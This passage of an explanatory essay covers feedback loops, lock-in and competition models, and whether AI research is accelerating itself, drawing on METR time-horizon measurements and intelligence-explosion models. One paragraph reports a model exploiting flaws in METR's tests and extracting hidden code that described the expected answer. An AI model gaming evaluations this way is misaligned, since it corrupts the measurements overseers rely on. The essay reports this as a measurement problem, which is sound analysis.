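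In the two-process example, if outside researchers improve A1 by 5% a year, A can't grow faster than 5% a year in the long run, however quickly the loop improves A2. If the system also speeds up work on A1, at the same rate of 40% times A, the two processes keep pace, so the growth exponent stays at 2 and growth keeps accelerating. But the loop that improves A1 may have a much longer generation time than the one that improves A2. For example, training an operator can take longer than building a machine, and growth would then still pause while the operators catch up.

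### A pause or an end

When a loop slows down, the useful evidence is mostly about the cause, because the same slowdown can come from a short-lived limit or a lasting one.

| Suspected cause | Evidence of a passing slowdown | Evidence of a lasting one |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | another method has a higher limit and is already improving | every known method runs into the same limit |
| Exhausted fuel | new fuel arrives fast enough to bring the gain back above 1 | nothing replaces the fuel already used |
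| Rising difficulty | growth fell when research effort stopped rising, and effort can rise again | growth keeps falling even though effort is rising |
| Bottleneck | adding the scarce input restores growth, and its supply can expand | adding it restores growth, but its supply is fixed |
| Balancing loop | the losses come from a cause that people can remove | the losses necessarily rise with the stock |

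Some of these tests require an experiment. If a laboratory suspects that it has too few computers, for example, it can give one team more of them and see whether that team's progress speeds up. If it doesn't, the bottleneck is probably elsewhere.

To check whether a loop is sustaining growth, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* recommends comparing the pace of improvement with the growth of research spending. If progress continues only because spending rises exponentially, the loop is not sustaining it, and growth will slow when spending levels off. For more than forty years, the growth rate of Moore's law alone would not have revealed its dependence on rising spending.

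A loop with a gain close to 1 is especially hard to judge. In Manaus, the average number of new infections per infected person fell to about 1 in late April 2020 and stayed there until mid-August. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as the end of the first wave. The number then began to rise again.

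## How loops widen small leads between competitors

Suppose two machine shops run the same amplifying loop, but one starts with 110 machines and the other with 100. Whether the first shop's lead grows depends on whether it is measured as the absolute gap (how many more machines the first shop has), the ratio (its stock divided by its rival's), or the delay (the time the rival needs to reach the first shop's present level).

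The table shows both shops over 18 years under dA/dt = 0.1A^r, where A is the number of machines in hundreds and r is the growth exponent. The leader starts with 110 machines and the follower with 100.

| Growth exponent | Leader | Follower | Absolute gap | Ratio | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1.04 | 12.0 months |
| r = 1 | 6.65 | 6.05 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 11.4 months |
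| r = 1.5 | 350 | 100 | 250 | 3.5 | 11.2 months |

The ratio started at 1.10, so it has fallen in the first case, stayed the same in the second and more than tripled in the third. The delay hasn't changed in any of them, because the speed of growth in this equation depends only on the level. A follower that reaches 1.1 is where the leader began and repeats the leader's path from there. When r is 1.5, the leader has 3.5 times as many machines as the follower in year 18, but the follower reaches the leader's year 18 total 11 months later.

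The ratio therefore equals the factor by which the follower will grow during the delay, so it can rise even if the follower falls no further behind in time.

This assumes the two shops don't affect each other. If they compete for the same customers, one shop's gain can slow the other's growth, and the delay can increase without limit.

### One pool of customers

The simplest model of a shared pool is Pólya's urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Every red draw makes red more likely on the next draw and black less likely.

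The probability of any particular sequence with k red draws out of n is

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!

All sequences of n draws with k reds are equally likely, whatever the order of the colours. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the total probability of k red draws is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 draws, the urn is as likely to have produced 100 reds as 50. Pemantle (2007) explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that red's share always settles down, but is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

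Early luck has lasting effects because each draw changes the shares less as the urn fills up. The first draw moves red's share from a half to either two thirds or one third, while the thousandth moves it by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But a lead in share doesn't widen on average. If red has two of the three balls, its share rises to three quarters with probability 2/3 and falls to a half with probability 1/3, so its average share after the draw is still two thirds.

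Stronger feedback does widen leads. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, study markets in which each new customer picks a product with a probability proportional to

αk^β

Here k is the number of customers the product already has, α is its attractiveness, and β is the strength of the feedback. In Pólya's urn, β is 1.

| Feedback strength | Equally attractive products | One product more attractive |
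|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | shares become equal | the better product gets a larger share, but the others survive |
| β = 1 | shares settle at random values | the better product's share approaches 100% |
| β above 1 | one product, chosen by luck, wins all but a finite number of customers | any product can win, and an early lead can outweigh quality |

So an inferior product can take the whole market only if β is above 1. Suppose β is 2, one product is 10% more attractive than its rival, and both already have many customers. The rival will almost certainly win if it starts with over 10% more customers.

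The threshold at 1 is the same one that separates exponential from singular growth, and a construction used by Gottfried and Grosskinsky shows why. In it, each product gains customers independently, at an average speed of αk^β when it has k customers. The order in which customers arrive is then exactly that of the urn. When β is above 1, each product would reach infinitely many customers in a finite time, and the first to do so wins every customer from some point on. The condition for this is that the sum of 1/f(k) over all k is finite, where f(k) is the speed at which a product with k customers gains new ones, which is the discrete counterpart of Ord's blow-up condition.

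Competition also has a counterpart to the narrow zone between exponential and singular growth. If f(k) is k ln k and the products are equally attractive, one product's share approaches 100%, but its rivals keep gaining customers indefinitely.

### Fame among scientists and songs

The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar loop in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968). Well-known scientists tend to receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. Recognition also adds to their confidence, which encourages them to take on risky but important problems. Resources and talent gather in the places that already have them. By the time Merton published *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), many researchers were studying this process under the name "cumulative advantage".

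Careers alone are weak evidence for the loop, because an unusually able scientist would succeed repeatedly even if fame had no effect. One would have to run the same career several times to separate ability from luck.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran eight copies of the same music market. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to songs, rate them and download them. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others into eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

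In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top.

In both experiments, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular in all eight worlds than in the group that saw no counts. Inequality was greater in the second experiment. The hits also varied from world to world. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group without counts, and the difference was again larger in the second experiment.

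Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's popularity among participants who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

Because the worlds had the same songs and similar listeners, this is strong evidence that the download counts caused the differences. How they did so in the second experiment is less clear, since a song at the top of a column is easier to find and some participants may have chosen it for its position, not because others liked it. That would still be an amplifying loop, but one caused by visibility instead of other listeners' opinions. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets, which also have advertising and reviews.

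### Increasing returns and lock-in

Someone who buys a machine usually has to keep it. The economist Brian Arthur studied such choices in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper that led to *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A technology has increasing returns to adoption if each new user makes it more attractive to the next, for example because experience leads to better designs.

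In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose this preference is worth 9.5 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds one point to its value. As long as neither technology leads by 10 adopters, all customers follow their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once A leads by 10, even customers who prefer B choose A. Every later customer then chooses A too, and the market is locked in.

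With these numbers, lock-in takes 100 customers on average. Before that point, the probability that A will win is

(10 + A's lead)/20

A lead of one customer gives A a 55% chance of winning the market, and a lead of five gives it 75%. Until lock-in, the feedback doesn't widen the lead, which changes only with the order in which customers arrive. After lock-in, the lead grows with every sale. A subsidy for B that could have tipped the market early on soon becomes too small to change anyone's choice.

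Arthur also describes cases without lock-in. If the benefits of experience run out at a different level for each technology, both can survive. If returns diminish, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good sites for dams, customers switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market splits evenly. The model assumes that nobody owns the technologies. In a real market, an owner who expected to win later might cut prices to attract the first customers.

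Lock-in can be harmless. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them keep to one side, everyone else does too, and neither side is better.

### Did the worse keyboard win?

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of an inferior technology that a market is said to have locked in. The economic historian Paul David made the claim famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), and Arthur tells a similar story. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys so that his typewriter would jam less often. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY and teachers taught it, which gave employers more reason to buy it. The layout stayed even after later machines solved the jamming problem. A rival layout from 1932, the Dvorak keyboard, was reportedly 35% faster but never caught on.

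In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the claim that Dvorak's keyboard layout was much better than QWERTY. They argued that the US Navy's wartime tests, a main source for the claim, were poorly controlled and that Dvorak himself was probably involved in them. A government test in the 1950s found no advantage in retraining QWERTY typists to use Dvorak's layout.

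They also argued that a large advantage would have given firms a reason to switch. For example, if a typist loses ten weeks of output to retraining, a 35% gain in speed makes up for it in about 29 weeks. An employer who owns the typewriters can switch without waiting for other firms. If the gain is only 4%, making up the lost output takes almost five years, and many typists will have left by then.

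Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger argument about keyboards. The history shows that an early standard can outlast the reason for choosing it, but there is little good evidence that this one was a costly mistake. Arthur's model doesn't depend on the keyboard example. According to Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the model's contribution was to show that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

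It is hard to show that a particular market failed to meet those conditions, because the losing technology never had the winner's years of development. Arthur suggests that steam might have been a better choice than petrol for cars. He cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam engine could match an ordinary car engine in weight and fuel costs. But a design study can't show how steam cars would have developed over several decades of competition.

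### A rival a few months behind

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. That would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The faster capability grows, the larger the gap that a given delay creates between competitors. If capability doubles every two years, a leader three months ahead of its rival is 9% more capable. If feedback shortens the doubling time to three months, and the rival goes through the same change three months later, the leader becomes twice as capable as the rival.

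This can happen even if growth doesn't become singular. Ord considers AI that makes research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. A three-month delay then equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

The ratio stops rising if the cycles reach a minimum length and each one multiplies capability by a constant. It falls back to 1 if both systems reach the same ceiling. However, Ord notes that an intelligence explosion may stall early because of limitations in the system that started it, so two explosions might not end at the same level.

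Followers can also copy leaders. The economists Jovanovic and MacDonald model an industry in which firms both innovate and imitate, and their technologies differ because the informational barriers between them are costly to overcome. Their model isn't about AI, but one can add copying to the race between the two machine shops.

Suppose copying closes a fifth of the percentage gap between the follower and the leader each year. If r is 1 or less, the loop doesn't widen that gap, so the follower catches up. If r is 1.5, the loop widens a small gap at half the growth rate. When growth starts at 10% a year, the loop widens the gap by only 5% a year, so copying is stronger at first. The loop becomes stronger than copying once growth exceeds 40% a year, around year 15. By then the leader's initial 10% advantage has shrunk to about 2%. It returns to 10% only a few months before growth in the model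 becomes infinite.

Copying can narrow a lead without slowing either competitor. When the door between the two lecture rooms was open, both rooms got louder while the difference in volume between them almost disappeared.

In a variant of Pólya's urn named after Bernard Friedman, each draw adds some balls of the colour drawn and a smaller number of the other colour. Pemantle reports that any early lead eventually disappears and the shares return to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and only one of the other. But this can take extremely long. If each draw adds three balls of its own colour and one of the other, the number of draws has to quadruple for the expected imbalance to halve. At 1,000 to one, the number of draws has to grow by a factor of about 10^150 for the same reduction.

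## What a growth curve can show about the loop behind it

Researchers could show that download counts helped create hits in the artificial music market because they ran the same market eight times. Most growth happens only once. People studying whether AI systems are speeding up their own development, for example, have a single history to examine, and they usually start with a rising curve.

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the time horizon of the leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An amplifying loop could produce such a curve, but so could steady growth in spending.

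### Early data and distant ceilings

The four growth laws compared earlier stayed within 1% of one another for a year. A logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, can look like an exponential for much longer. Suppose the machine shop with room for 1,000 machines starts with 10 and would grow by 10% a year if space were unlimited. After 24 years it has 100 machines, compared with 110 in a shop with unlimited space.

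In principle, the early data already reveal the ceiling. The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls in a straight line as the level rises, and it reaches zero at the ceiling. Two measurements are enough to draw that line. If growth is g₁ at level A₁ and g₂ at level A₂, the ceiling is

K = A₁ + g₁(A₂ − A₁)/(g₁ − g₂)

But early on the two growth rates are almost equal, so the formula divides by a very small number. In the table, the true ceiling is 1,000, and the owner correctly measures growth of 9.9% at 10 machines but makes an error of 0.2 percentage points in the second measurement.

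| Machines at second measurement | Years elapsed | True growth | Ceiling if the measurement is too low | Ceiling if it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 9.8% | 340 | none |
| 50 | 17 | 9.5% | 670 | 1,990 |
| 100 | 24 | 9.0% | 820 | 1,280 |
| 250 | 35 | 7.5% | 920 | 1,090 |
| 500 | 46 | 5.0% | 960 | 1,040 |

At 20 machines, the error can make the estimated limit a third of its true value or make growth appear to speed up. The estimate doesn't come within 5% of the true limit until the floor is half full.

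METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks the measure, mentions this problem. It explains that METR doesn't fit a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because small differences in early data would lead to "wildly different asymptotes". For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is good evidence against those two shapes over that period. But a logistic curve with a distant ceiling would have fitted about as well as the exponential.

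It is also hard to tell whether growth is accelerating. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons in January with a larger set of tasks, the doubling time depended heavily on which models it included.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
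| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row combines the new estimates with old ones for the earliest models. Either steady acceleration or a single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would make the doubling times fall like this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, notes that the first hint of a speed-up, in the 2025 paper, was based on only six data points.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an older model, by 35% and 57%, and raised that of the newer GPT-5 by 55%. This made the line steeper, although the models were the same. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

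### The choice of scale

Even with perfect data, whether growth counts as linear or exponential can depend on the unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with chess programs, whose strength researchers usually measure in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year (10^(50/400) is about 1.33). One could equally call this progress exponential, although papers sometimes contrast chess with other fields because its progress is "only" linear.

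The same goes for super-exponential growth. Ord's measure, whose monthly growth rises from 10% to 20% to 30%, increases roughly as e^(0.05t²). Its logarithm is 0.05t², which has a growth exponent of 0.5 and a falling percentage growth rate, so the same progress would look slower than exponential if reported as a logarithm.

Singular growth usually remains singular after such a change of scale. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. Suppose A equals 1 divided by the number of years left. One day before the end, A is 365 and its logarithm is 5.9. One second before the end, A is about 32 million and its logarithm is 17. Both become infinite at the same moment, but the logarithm grows so little beforehand that someone with only the earlier data would find little sign of the singularity on that scale.

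### Measures that can reach infinity

The same growth can reach a singularity on one of the two scales and not on the other if one scale has a maximum. Engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. Suppose an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. Its mean time between failures, counted in tasks, is 1 divided by the failure rate, so it starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten.

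This curve is a hyperbola with a growth exponent of 2, like the one for Solomonoff's self-accelerating computers. Yet nothing in the example feeds back. The failure rate falls in a straight line until the system reaches 100% reliability in month ten. Ord compares the curve's infinity to the one at a black hole's event horizon in the equations of 1916, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

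Ord thinks METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. METR runs each model several times on every task, fits a curve that predicts success from how long the task takes a human, and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%. A system with an infinite horizon would never fail on tasks of this kind, however long, but it might still be unable to learn from experience on the job or come up with original ideas. Because the horizon measures the length of tasks and not the speed of work, Ord doubts that a rising horizon would do much to shorten the cycles of AI research.

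In practice, METR runs out of suitable tasks long before the measured horizon could approach infinity. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

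In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

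This matters for the loop because AI research includes both kinds of work. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a research direction was worth choosing takes much longer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark curve greatly overstates progress on real research. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task that the company's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. The curve for easily checked tasks could therefore be steep even if the loop is much weaker than the curve suggests.

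### Growth in outside inputs

Even a perfect measure of research ability would not show what made that ability grow. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of how fast the main inputs have grown. The computing power used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

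These inputs could produce an exponential curve without feedback, even if no AI system ever helped to build another. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the time horizon rises by 0.86% for each 1% of extra compute. The horizon then grows 3.6-fold a year, which roughly matches its seven-month doubling time.

Outside inputs can also make growth accelerate for a while. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster trend since 2024 to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If reinforcement learning's share of training compute rises from 1% to 50% in two years, its compute grows by a factor 50 times larger than total training compute does. After that, its share can at most double, so the post predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027. Todd warns in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos is a single data point, and that an unusually large increase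 in training compute may explain its jump in ability.

METR was able to examine such explanations more closely at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks with internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress at roughly twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The data included unreleased models. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

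METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough. It concluded that these might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted, and it attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI. This analysis is much stronger evidence than the curve alone. However, METR acknowledged that its index covers easily checked tasks and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the argument.

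Computing power is an outside input to a narrowly drawn loop, but a wider loop includes the chips that companies buy with revenue from better models. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies finance their spending largely through outside investment, so this wider loop currently depends heavily on what investors expect.

### Fast progress and weak feedback

Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI research amplifies itself. In his model, research amplifies itself when R, the strength of feedback relative to rising difficulty, is above 1. A laboratory that hires more people or buys more computers speeds up its research, but it also reaches the harder problems sooner. In the simplest version of the model, these two effects scale together and R stays the same. A laboratory with an R of 0.5 can therefore improve its models very quickly if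 it spends enough, even though the effect of each improvement on later research dies away.

Conversely, a laboratory can cross the threshold without any visible change. Suppose R is 1.05, an improvement takes half a year to affect further research, and research proceeds at the starting pace in the earlier table. The extra capability from a small improvement then grows by about 3% a year. This growth is self-amplifying, but it would be very hard to detect in noisy test scores.

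Feedback below the threshold can also have a large effect. In one of Burtsev's simulations, R never reaches 1, but feedback still shortens the time to a high level of capability from 96 years to 74. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not as a forecast.

### Testing the loop itself

One way to separate feedback from outside inputs is to hold those inputs fixed. Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration requires the growth rate to rise while staff and computing power stay constant. AI companies are unlikely to freeze both for an experiment, but researchers can correct for some of the growth in inputs.

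Algorithmic efficiency does this for training compute, because it measures how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, became 700 times more efficient by 2026, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Buying more chips for the final training run would not have contributed to that. But companies also had more researchers and more chips for experiments over those years, so this curve needs to be corrected for those increases too.

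Another test is to cut one link and see whether growth changes. The music experiment did this by hiding download counts from one group. The equivalent in AI research would be to compare developers who use AI with others who don't, but this has become difficult. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that developers now rely on AI so much that they won't join a control group without it. They also work differently when they use AI, so the time they spend on a task is no longer a simple measure of their productivity.

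A trial could avoid the first problem by randomly giving some researchers the newest model and others an older one. This would also come closer to measuring the loop, which depends on how much a *better* model speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest another experiment, in which companies randomly vary how much labour and computing power teams receive. Since this is expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

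If researchers can measure every link, they can calculate the strength of the whole loop. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capability by 2%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3%. Multiplying these two elasticities gives 0.6 for the loop through capability. If efficiency gains also make further gains easier to find, with an elasticity of 0.3, adding that brings the total to 0.9. Because the total is below 1, the percentage growth rate would fall if the outside inputs stopped growing.

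The result of this calculation also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, as long as researchers use the same scale for both links. For example, squaring every capability score doubles the first elasticity to 4% and halves the second to 0.15%, but their product is still 0.6.

Burtsev recommends tracking improvements across development cycles. Suppose a new technique makes one generation of models 10% better at research. If this makes the next generation 6% better than it would otherwise have been, and the one after that 3.6% better, the effect fades. If the gains are instead 11% and 12.1%, the effect amplifies itself. The hard part is estimating how good each generation would have been without the technique.

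One also has to know how much of each gain carries over to the next model. For example, an AI system might propose twice as many experiments, but if the staff can review only as many as before, the extra proposals add nothing to its successor. Burtsev's list of quantities to measure therefore includes the share of gains that reach the next model, the length of each cycle, and how quickly research gets harder.

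### Why singular growth stays out of reach of measurement

These tests can show whether a loop is amplifying now and how strongly, but not whether its growth is singular. That depends on levels the process has yet to reach, as Ord points out, and measurements cover only a finite range.

For example, suppose A grows exponentially at 10% a year from 1 to 1,000, which takes 69 years. Above 1,000, its growth rate rises in proportion to its level, so that dA/dt is 0.1A²/1,000. A becomes infinite ten years after passing 1,000.

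The opposite can happen too. In the earlier example, where each cycle was 10% shorter than the last, growth seemed headed for infinity in year 10 but became exponential once the cycles reached their minimum length.

Ord still treats an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also want to know whether the elasticity is rising or falling and how far the generation time can shrink. Even this may not be enough close to a threshold, because available measures of intelligence are rough.

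## The argument from feedback to an intelligence explosion

In a 1965 passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

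That conclusion needs more support than Good gave it. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one 5% better than itself, and the next gain is 2.5%. Every machine designs a better one, but if the gains keep halving, no machine is ever more than 22% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues similarly write that even if AI can do all AI research, an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or the loop runs into a bottleneck.

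The full argument needs five premises:

- AI systems can do the research that improves AI systems.
- Better AI systems do this research better.
- The gain from each cycle outweighs the rising difficulty of the next one.
- No other input, such as computing power or data, runs short.
- All of this remains true over a wide range of capability.

### AI systems as researchers

AI has done parts of this research for years. Ord mentions a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used it to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the main calculation in these networks. More recently, AI systems have written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them step by step.

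Research also involves choosing worthwhile questions and judging results, and the evidence on whether AI can do these well is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human researchers' ideas, and another that found weaknesses in both judgement and execution in four autonomous research attempts.

A feedback loop can exist even if AI does only part of the work, but the work it can't do limits how fast the loop can run. Suppose a project takes ten months, and people have to do one month of the work. Even an infinitely fast AI system could only shorten the project to one month.

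Better AI systems could speed up research by being cheaper, so that a company can run more of them, or by being more intelligent, so that each has better ideas. Recent economic models mostly cover the first possibility. Ord points out that they describe a "labour explosion", in which the number of AI researchers explodes, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Cunningham and colleagues write that the returns to intelligence are still poorly understood.

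### The standard model

Most of these models start from Charles Jones's equation for research:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A now stands for algorithmic efficiency in training AI systems, and L for the amount of research labour. As before, δ is basic productivity, λ accounts for duplicated work, and β accounts for rising difficulty.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed amount of computing power, C. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so

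L = CA

This assumes that better algorithms make AI systems cheaper to run as well as to train. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the standard growth equation with a growth exponent of

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth accelerates if r is above 1, which means that λ has to be larger than β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and growth accelerates. If β is 0.8, r is 0.8 and growth slows. The table shows how long repeated doublings of efficiency take if the first takes one year.

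| Doublings completed | Years if β = 0.4 | Years if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 5.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 101 |
| All doublings together | 7.7 | infinite |

Feedback makes a large difference in both columns. If the number of researchers were fixed and the first year were the same, ten doublings would take 47 years at a β of 0.4 and 344 years at a β of 0.8.

### Returns to research

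The condition that λ exceeds β is the same as

λ/β > 1

The returns to research, λ/β, are the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. Extra effort speeds up progress at first, but the higher efficiency then makes new ideas harder to find, so the extra speed fades.

When AI systems do the research, the ratio λ/β acts as a loop gain. Suppose a laboratory buys 1% more chips for its AI researchers. If λ/β is 1.5, efficiency eventually rises by 1.5%, which has the same effect as adding 1.5% more AI researchers. They raise efficiency by another 2.25%, and each later gain is larger still. If λ/β is 0.75, the gains shrink from 0.75% to 0.56% to 0.42% and so on, and efficiency ends up 3% higher.

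Some authors use r for λ/β, and others use it for the growth exponent 1 + λ − β. In the accelerating example, λ/β is 1.5 but the growth exponent is 1.2. Both quantities cross 1 at the same point, so a reader who mixes them up will still correctly predict whether growth accelerates but will get the dates wrong. With a growth exponent of 1.5 instead of 1.2, the doublings would take 3.4 years in total instead of 7.7.

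Good's argument requires β to be smaller than λ. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above 0, so it doesn't refute the argument, though it is often taken to. In the chip industry, transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort, so returns to research were about 5, even though research productivity fell steeply. If chips had supplied all of the industry's research labour, this ratio would have implied rapidly accelerating growth.

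The same comparison is possible for AI. If algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than research effort at a steady pace, returns to research are above 1. But this comparison uses the past to predict a very different situation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI researchers, human researchers and computing power all contribute to the same kind of research effort, so that data on human research can show what AI research would achieve. If AI systems are good at different parts of research than people are, the ratio from past human research may not apply to them.

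### Two threshold conditions that agree

Two papers from 2026 derive thresholds for AI research in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products, while Burtsev asks whether a small improvement grows or fades over several development cycles. In the standard model, both conditions reduce to λ/β > 1.

For Cunningham and colleagues, a 1% gain in efficiency affects the speed of progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is, with an elasticity of 1 − β, and it adds AI labour, with an elasticity of λ. Growth accelerates if

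(1 − β) + λ > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives λ/β > 1.

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. With x = ln A, the standard model becomes

dx/dt = δC^λ × e^(−βx) × e^(λx)

The term e^(−βx) describes rising difficulty, and e^(λx) describes feedback. His threshold number R divides the strength of feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, which gives λ/β directly. (Burtsev also uses the letter λ, but for the growth rate of a small improvement.)

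| Quantity compared with 1 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total elasticity (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| The same condition, rearranged | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| R (Burtsev) | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The agreement means that the threshold doesn't depend on the method of derivation, but real AI research may not follow the standard model, in which 1% more efficiency always means 1% more effective research labour. Both papers allow for weaker links. When rearranged, Cunningham and colleagues' condition multiplies returns to research (λ/β) by two further elasticities, one from algorithmic efficiency to capability and one from capability to research effort. If the product of these two elasticities is 0.5, returns to research have to exceed 2.

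### Loops through chips and the economy

The standard model holds computing power fixed, but AI systems could also help design chips, and the income from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in the model if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes this as a contest between the "drag" of diminishing returns and the "push" of self-improvement.

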